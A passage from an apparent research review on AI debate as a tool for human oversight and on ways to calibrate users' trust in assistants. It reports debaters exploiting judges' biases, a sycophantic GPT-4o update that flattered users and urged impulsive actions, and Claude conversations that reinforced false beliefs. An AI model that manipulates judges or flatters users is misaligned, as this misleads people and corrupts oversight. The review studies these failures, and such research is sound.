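*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people in the United States with strong views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

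| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's lead in final accuracy was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of that lead existed before the judges read any arguments. It is unclear whether debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, since the difference was not significant in a model that accounted for repeated judgements by the same person (p = 0.13).

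The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so both groups started slightly worse than that and only the debate judges ended up better. These scores are rough because not all judges used the confidence scale as a probability. Some gave less than 40% confidence to the answer they had just chosen out of two.

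Some of debate's lead over consultancy could be due to the judges rather than the format. All the consultancy sessions came first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice.

Consultancy also looks bad partly because the consultant was wrong so often. The results imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would do about as well as the debate judges. Most assistants are right more often than that on ordinary questions, so the experiment is more relevant to an AI that a developer has no reason to trust.

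### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. In the debate condition, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 before choosing again.

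Debate raised the accuracy of 92 judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not detectably change the accuracy of 80 other judges, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate judges' confidence rose by only 10 points.

A final score of 57.6% from 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing. But two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48% to 59% correct, which is very unlikely to be luck. The researchers wrote the statements and no expert in the topics checked them, so a few of the "right" answers may be disputable.

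### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Accuracy can rise because judges drop wrong answers or because they keep right ones. The published figures make it possible to separate the two:

| Experiment | Judgements | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 46% | 31% |
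| Carro and colleagues, debate | 324 | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, consultancy corrected at least as large a share of the wrong answers as debate did. Debate did better overall because far fewer judges abandoned a right answer. The same pattern held among the COVID-19 judges who were at least 70% sure of their first answer. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of their wrong answers and debate 33.3%, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29). They abandoned 26.7% of their right answers with consultancy and 13.1% with debate.

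Judges changed their answer in 60% of the sessions where a consultant disagreed with them, so they were persuaded more often than not, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges often resisted. A consultant arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had been wrong, and one arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of those who had been right. Someone who already knew the right answer could therefore correct more people with a single consultant arguing for it than with a debate, but debate is useful when nobody knows which AI to believe.

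### Whether these beliefs were entrenched

Few of the beliefs in these experiments were clearly entrenched. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people have weak opinions. The 92 debate judges rated their confidence in their first answers at 58 out of 100 on average, so many were close to guessing. Even so, those who started with the false general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, up from 20%. Their accuracy stayed below 50% in every format the researchers tried.

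The COVID-19 sceptics held firm political views, but those views hardly affected their answers. Before the debates, they were right about 62% of the claims, compared with 64% for mainstream judges. Many of the claims concerned details that neither camp has a settled position on, and a person who trusts masks may be reluctant to accept that cloth ones are inferior. The experiment therefore shows that sceptics can learn from a debate about a detail. The researchers didn't test whether the debates changed their minds about vaccines.

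The closest thing to an entrenched belief in either experiment is a wrong answer held with high confidence. In the COVID-19 sessions, debate corrected a third of these answers, compared with about 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence. But a confident person may still change their mind quickly, and neither team measured how much evidence judges had for their first answers. Both teams also studied beliefs about single answers, not about how reliable an AI is.

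### Whether a correction carries over

Carro and colleagues tested with 89 people whether learning from a debate helps someone answer other questions on the same subject. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Someone who learned from it that supersonic airliners once flew should be better able to answer a later question, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

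Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on a new question after it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, mainly because other judges scored a similar 57.6% on the question they had read about. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the plausible range for the true figure, 49% to 67%, includes both no carry-over and complete carry-over. An experiment would need roughly 300 people to detect an effect of this size reliably. Judges also hadn't answered the new question before the debate, so the rise could mean that the new questions were slightly easier.

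Even a clear result would have shown an effect only on closely related questions. The researchers had told the debaters to keep their arguments consistent with the general statement, so a judge could read that Concorde had carried passengers and then work out the answer about the crash. The result would not have shown whether a debate about aircraft makes someone more careful about an unrelated topic, such as quantum computers.

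### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, but only after the judges had answered individually, so the groups never met. The accuracy of the groups' majority answers rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

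Much of the 19-point gain comes from majority voting. A majority of three independent judges is right 42.5% of the time if each judge is right 45% of the time, and 62% of the time if each is right 58% of the time. Voting makes a group worse than its members when they are usually wrong and better when they are usually right, so it enlarged the improvement that the debate had produced. The final score is a fairer measure of what voting adds, and it is only a few points higher than that of single judges. Weighting by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72, both before and after the debate.

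Judges' confidence still helped predict whether they were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and send the others to experts, although a cut-off of 85% confidence would keep only about a quarter of the verdicts.

Discussing the debate didn't make people more accurate. In groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AIs also became more confident without a significant gain in accuracy. Discussion may therefore make confidence less useful for deciding which verdicts to keep.

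### The contrast with AI judges

Developers want to know whether debate also helps AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. Carro and colleagues got mixed results. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, whereas people who actually held that belief improved from 20% to 44%.

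These results are weaker evidence about AI judges than they seem. The models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn. Those with an assigned belief were told to answer from that point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that stuck to the false answer may just have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, and it was right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about today's AI judges.

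### Errors that a debater could exploit

A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's predictable mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to appeal to a known bias in human judgement, without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

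Only 30% of judges who read a debate with one slanted side could tell which side it was. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, although people who notice a slant may also be better judges in other ways. The study used only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at slanting would probably have less effect.

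Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each debate in both orders.

The slanting in this experiment followed instructions, so it doesn't show that an AI would learn to do it. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters did learn to exploit an AI judge, though training also improved answers to mathematics problems. They also cite Kenton and colleagues, who found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. So debate may still be better than that method even if debaters find some of the judge's weak points.

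The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the number. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of AI judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers in 14 of the 20 set-ups. A model trained on such verdicts would often be rewarded for convincing mistakes but seldom denied a reward for a correct answer.

### Juries and new rules

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury would be harder to exploit than one judge, but that a larger jury doesn't help if its members share a bias. Carro and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges fit this argument fairly well. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% when the panel used a mixture of models and assigned personalities. In the panels of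 identical models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so discussion spread the majority's view whether or not it was correct.

A human jury can still be wrong after a debate if most of its members share a mistake. In groups where most members started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right 19% of the time before the debate and 44% after it, so a developer who recruited such a jury would still get more wrong labels than right ones. None of these panels faced a debater trying to exploit them, so the main argument for diverse juries remains untested.

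*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the rules of debate instead. Irving assumes people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One AI, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into questions a person can answer. The other, Bob, may overrule the person's answers, but only on that small share of questions. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob can defeat it by overruling that answer. She can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

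It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring a judge's error rate. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter. The debaters influence which questions reach the judge, and a dishonest one might steer the debate towards that 1%, where the judge is always wrong. Irving raises this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it. When a reader asked how to measure the error rate without knowing the right answers, he suggested that larger teams with more time and expertise could recheck some of the judge's answers.

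Much of this still needs testing on people. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting, pooled judgements and discussion among raters as open questions. It also notes that in earlier human experiments, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Rahman, Carro and Liu and their colleagues used short arguments in their experiments with human judges, so the judges were unlikely to get lost in them.

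### How long a correction lasts

The judges in those three experiments gave their final answers soon after reading the arguments, and the researchers didn't ask them again later. A judge who changed her mind about cloth masks may have changed it back within a week, especially if her friends still held the old view. The experiments also had no comparison group that simply thought again or looked the answer up, so the researchers can't say how much of the correction required a debate.

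Raters' labels stay in the dataset even if their new beliefs fade, so the important question for raters is whether labels from debates train a more truthful model. None of these three teams trained a model on such labels. For a user, the correction has to last until she acts on it. If a debate persuades Nadia that a vaccine is safe and her appointment is next month, she needs to remember why she changed her mind when someone tells her the opposite before then.

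## Randomised tests of ways to improve users' calibration

Most users read a single AI answer, perhaps with a disclaimer or a link, rather than a debate between two AIs. Developers can easily change such details, and researchers have tested several changes in randomised experiments. A change may raise or lower users' trust in all the AI's answers, or it may help them tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Many of the disappointing results below come from changes that were meant to help users tell the difference but shifted their overall trust instead.

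### Less trust and better judgement

Suppose Nadia's assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. She can't tell which ones, so she accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A general warning lowers both rates to 70%. If she instead gets an aid that makes errors easier to spot, she still accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
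|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| General warning | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| Aid that exposes errors | 72 | 8 | 90% |

The warning keeps her from acting on four wrong answers, but also on 16 right ones. It is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as doing without a right one. This may be true for a medicine's dose, but probably not for museum opening hours.

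If the assistant were right only 20 times in 100, the same warning would lead her to reject 16 wrong answers and four right ones. So a general drop in trust can help someone who trusts a poor system too much, but it harms someone using a good one. An experimenter who reports only that people accepted fewer wrong answers hasn't shown that they judged any better, because they may have accepted fewer right answers too.

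### Outcome feedback

Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned from an assistant's record only when they saw the correct answers, so telling people after each decision whether the AI was right (outcome feedback) looks like a promising remedy. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people in total.

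Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date. The model was right about 79% of the time, more often than people were on their own.

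Feedback raised the weight people gave to the model's prediction by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy much less, reducing people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, and the second reduction could easily be due to chance. The charts had no reliable effect on the weight people gave to the prediction and no detectable effect on accuracy.

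One reason is that feedback made people more erratic. The share of revisions that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When people followed the model and then learned that their first guess had been closer, they trusted it less on the next couple and often went against it. This resembles the quick abandonment that Dietvorst and colleagues found, since a single couple is weak evidence about a model.

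Even the modest gain in accuracy may partly result from how Ahn and colleagues measured it. Their main measure was the distance between the final prediction and the outcome, which favours exaggerated predictions. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, someone who says 70% will be off by 42 points on average, while someone who says 100% will be off by only 30.

Outcome feedback here mostly reduced under-trust, by getting people to rely more on a model that was better than they were. With a bad assistant, it can also reduce over-trust, as it did for the students in Jones and colleagues' study. In both cases people learned how good the system was overall, which is different from learning to spot its mistakes. The participants were all new to the model and had ten scored rounds with it. Feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer, and users who already know it seldom need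 to ask the model.

### Explanations and links to sources

The charts in that experiment described how a model worked, whereas a chatbot's explanation is usually an argument for its answer, and people respond to it differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States eight hard two-choice questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was right half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all four kinds.

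| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which reduced both over-trust and under-trust.

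Links helped, which is a little surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them, though people who open links may be more careful anyway. Even 37% is low, given that the links led to real and relevant pages. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their answers, and even an unopened link can make a wrong answer seem more credible.

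People also noticed some contradictions. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained one. For example, one explanation answered yes to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, and there were only three. Still, the difference suggests a danger in training that makes explanations more coherent without making answers more accurate, as happened to one model in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

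Whether a developer should show explanations depends on how accurate the assistant is. At Theta's 50% accuracy, people did best with links alone (53% correct). If the assistant were right 80% of the time and people agreed at the same rates, they would be correct 69% of the time with both explanations and links, 66% with explanations alone, 65% with links alone and 58% with neither. At that accuracy, the extra agreement from explanations would do more good than harm, although people might behave differently with a better assistant.

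### Telling people to be sceptical

Most chatbots carry a warning, perhaps because one is so easy to add. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a fairly elaborate warning in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted images alone in a first session, then with advice from a simulated AI in a second. Two of the experiments used geometric shapes that followed a hidden rule, and two used photographs mixed with AI-generated pictures. The advice was right 90% of the time at first, got worse in steps to 45%, then returned to 90%.

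Before the second session, some people read that the AI was very good but made some errors, and that they should use its advice. Others also read that its errors could be obvious to a human, that intuition was useful for spotting them, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves.

The sceptical instructions hardly changed how often people accepted advice. People who read them accepted 85.1% of the right advice and 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for the others. The AI was right about 80% of the time, as in Nadia's example, so out of every 100 pieces of advice, people who read the instructions accepted about 0.6 fewer right ones and 0.4 fewer wrong ones. In a finer analysis, sceptical participants gained slightly less from right advice and were not clearly harmed less by wrong advice.

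Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit, and the online version of the same task showed the opposite, so the benefit was probably due to chance. The comparison was also rather weak because both groups had read that the AI made errors, so we can't use it to judge what happens to people who have had no warning. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings did reduce the bias that people picked up from an AI.

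In the first experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for an AI's plan, from which the researchers had removed a key step. The instructions used the wording that chatbots actually use to remind people that such systems make mistakes and suggest checking important information. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step. There was no group without the reminder, so it may have helped a few people, but it clearly wasn't enough. In a second experiment, with 300 people, receiving the AI's advice made people more confident in the AI and in themselves.

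A disclaimer did better in one part of *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

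All three changes reduced over-reliance in some settings, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI's advice overall, including when it was good. The exception was the disclaimer on the logic questions, which made people better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. It didn't have this effect when people estimated the number of beans in jars. This may be because people can reread a logical argument and find the flaw, but have no way to check a count of beans they can't see. If so, telling users to check an answer helps only when they have a way to check it. However, this result is based on only two questions.

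### Stating what a model can't do

A developer can describe an AI's particular weaknesses instead of giving a general warning. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 418 people in the United Kingdom, using an AI that assesses skin lesions. Participants got one of five introductions. The plainest had no examples. Others had examples in which the AI was confident, examples in which it was unsure, or one of each. The fullest also showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

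Participants then looked at 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Compared with the plainest introduction, the fullest one changed these ratings, but inconsistently, and it didn't reliably change scores on a general trust questionnaire. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or at its worst made no detectable difference. Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because they didn't know the true diagnoses.

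Ventura and colleagues argue that experience mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's accuracy, and the introduction for about 3%. However, this measure would produce a similar result even if nobody had noticed how accurate the AI was. If everyone rated every set at 70%, that gap would depend entirely on the AI's accuracy in each set. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

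The experiment was meant to help with both kinds of misplaced trust, but participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the results can't show whether stating a model's limits helps new users avoid its errors.

### Practice at finding faults

A more active approach is to let people find the AI's weaknesses themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right on eight reviews out of ten. After judging ten reviews, most participants practised on eight more. They saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted, corrected the highlighting where it seemed wrong, said whether the verdict was right, and then learned the answer. A comparison group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. Everyone then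 judged ten more.

The people who practised did worse afterwards:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Followed the AI when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The figures in the second and third rows both fell, so people had not reduced one kind of error by making more of another. They were still far too pessimistic about the AI. Both before and after the practice, they thought it had been right on about six of the ten reviews.

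He and colleagues suspect that the practice left a bad impression by exposing the AI's weaknesses. This may have happened because the researchers, to give a balanced view, chose practice reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time, although it was wrong on only a fifth of the others. Someone who correctly believed the AI was 80% accurate, as firmly as if she had checked ten answers, would reasonably lower her estimate to 67% after seeing four failures in eight if she didn't know the sample was unrepresentative. A trainer could avoid this by choosing examples that match the AI's normal error rate, or by telling people that failures are over-represented.

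A poor impression can then last, as in Rabin and Schrag's model. Consistent with this, in the group that saw the worst failures first, the rate at which people gave up a wrong first answer for correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. But the differences between the orders were not statistically significant. The practice groups also didn't change significantly more than the comparison group, so tiredness may explain part of the decline, as sessions averaged 51 minutes. The experiment shows fairly well that this kind of practice didn't help, but less clearly that it did harm.

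### Showing uncertainty

Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect of the three changes in Bo and colleagues' experiment, and people liked the advice less. Marking doubtful answers could help users decide what to check, but one difficulty is that the highlighting reflects the model's uncertainty about its next word. A model can be uncertain between two ways of phrasing a correct fact, or assign high probability to every word of a false statement, and most readers wouldn't know this.

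A plain statement of confidence avoids that confusion but still has to be accurate. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study became more overconfident when they saw a model's confidence, because the model was itself overconfident.

Even a useful signal can lead people to reject too many answers. Suppose Nadia's assistant marks 30 of its 100 answers as uncertain, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones. She accepts 90% of the unmarked answers and 40% of the marked ones, for a total of 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Without the marks, she accepted 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. She now tells right answers from wrong ones better, but she rejects nine more right answers to avoid six wrong ones, because most of the marked answers are right. She would do better to check the marked answers than to reject them.

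### Answering first and other ways of making people think

Many designers try to stop people from accepting AI answers without thinking, usually by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The drawback is that people may defend an answer once they have committed to it.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with conflicting results on whether experts should answer before seeing an AI's advice. In one, by Yin and colleagues, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they answered first. In the other, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's reading first, and those who had already answered rarely changed their minds.

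An experiment with 50 licensed pharmacists measured trust rather than accuracy. The pharmacists checked whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. In one block of 100 bottles, they saw the AI's assessment from the start. In another, they decided first, and the AI's assessment interrupted them only if it differed from their decision. They learned after each bottle whether the AI had been right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Trust changed most after interruptions. When the AI wrongly flagged the right pills, trust fell about two points more after an interruption than when the pharmacist had seen the error from the start.

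An AI that speaks up only when it disagrees protects against over-trust, but it can make skilled users trust it too little. A pharmacist who makes no mistakes will be interrupted only when the AI is wrong, however accurate it is. She would have good reason to think it was useless, and might then dismiss a correct warning if she later made a mistake. In this experiment, she would also have seen a message each time the AI agreed with her.

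Another way to make people think is to give them hints. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people whose advice only implied the answer were better at keeping their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Everyone, including the comparison group, had answered before seeing the advice, so answering first was not enough to prevent poor decisions. In some settings, people's confidence rose more after relying on the wrong source than after relying on the right one.

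Forced reflection may do more to help people judge their own understanding. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people learned an academic concept and solved a puzzle using one of four versions of a chatbot. Those with the standard version thought they understood the material well but learned the least. People judged their understanding most accurately with a version built around self-explanation, though it took more effort. Those given guided hints learned the most. People who know what they don't understand are probably better placed to judge an AI's answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

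### Explanations and apologies after an error

After an AI makes a mistake, its developer may want to win back the user's trust, which is a good aim only if the trust is deserved. An apology alone gives the user no evidence about whether the next answer will be correct, so she has no reason to change her estimate. A true explanation of the mistake can improve her discrimination, meaning her ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, if she learns that the assistant used last winter's timetable, she can check the date next time and keep using the assistant for everything else.

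Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested explanations on 294 people in South Korea who had invested in funds. Participants received imaginary investment advice in three rounds. For two of the three groups, the advice in the second round lost money. One of these two groups then read a message that explained the loss, described the adviser's limits and gave some guidance for the future. Han and Ko conclude that explanations helped repair trust, because trust rose more from the second round to the third in the group that read one.

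The final ratings make this conclusion doubtful. On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 4.50 at the start to 4.75 at the end in the group with an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 in the group without. Because the groups finished almost level, the one that recovered more must have fallen further in the second round, before the explanation. Trust also ended higher than it began in the group that saw no error, so another round of advice may have been enough to repair trust. These averages combine people with AI and human advisers.

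The decisions were hypothetical, and nobody had to choose between good and bad advice. The experiment targeted under-trust after an error, and it can't show whether the regained trust was deserved.

Correcting the mistake may matter more than explaining it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continually compared an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness, and responded when the gap grew too large. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust where the researchers observed them. But this was a 15-session trial of the software, without random assignment. A correction can also close the gap by raising the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness without changing the user's trust.

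### Views that people already hold

Most of these participants were new to the AI. Those in the study by He and colleagues had done ten tasks with it before the practice, and those in Han and Ko's study had seen one or two rounds of advice. None of the experiments recruited people because they had trusted or distrusted a particular AI for months, so we can learn little about entrenched views from these results.

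Firm views are also harder to change. The practice reviews that should lower a newcomer's estimate from 80% to 67% should lower the same estimate only to 78% for a user who is as sure of it as if she had checked a hundred answers. An intervention that works on newcomers may therefore do very little for regular users, even those whose confidence comes from answers they read but never checked.

The effects described here were also measured in the same session as the intervention, or minutes after it. Some lessons last, like the training in probability that Irving and Askell found encouraging, but that training taught a skill people could keep using. A disclaimer has to work every time someone reads an answer, and an experiment with four or fifteen questions can't show whether anyone still reads it at the thousandth answer.

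## Records of deployed systems and surveys of users

Companies' records, chat logs and surveys can sometimes show what happens to people who have used an AI for months, which an hour-long experiment can't. But the people in them weren't randomly assigned to use an AI, and usually nobody knows which answers were right. This evidence can show that a pattern found in the laboratory also occurs in ordinary use, but it seldom shows why.

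### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as overly flattering and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

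OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

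This is close to what Shapira and colleagues' mathematics predicts when raters have a mild preference for agreement. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. It also didn't describe a version of the model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, preferences and usage were compared with other people's. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

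The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn the same kind of rating that the trial counted. Averaging over all conversations can also make sycophancy look like a modest improvement. Suppose users hold a mistaken belief in 5% of conversations, and a new model raises approval of those conversations from 60% to 80% by agreeing with the users more often. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point.

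Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback. In response, it changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback thus helped to reveal the problem, though it had probably also helped to cause it. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give its hands-on testers more say, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. These steps correct the developer's mistake, but neither account covers whether users gave up any beliefs that the update had encouraged.

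### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Claude users' ratings show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions studied what they call disempowerment, when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

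Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. The distortion usually came from Claude agreeing with something the user already thought, and rarely from outright invention. Most of these users sought agreement and built on it, and few checked the idea against anything else.

For the ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and in those where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values.

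That last contrast partly reflects how the researchers identified the cases. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs of a harmful action often included regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to approve of it. Some of the high approval in the false-belief cases may also come from how they were identified, because one sign of having adopted a belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that is probably pleased.

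The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. The randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence that agreement itself raises ratings. The Claude data show that the pattern also appears when people rate real conversations about their own lives. Anthropic's researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

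### Chat logs from people with delusions

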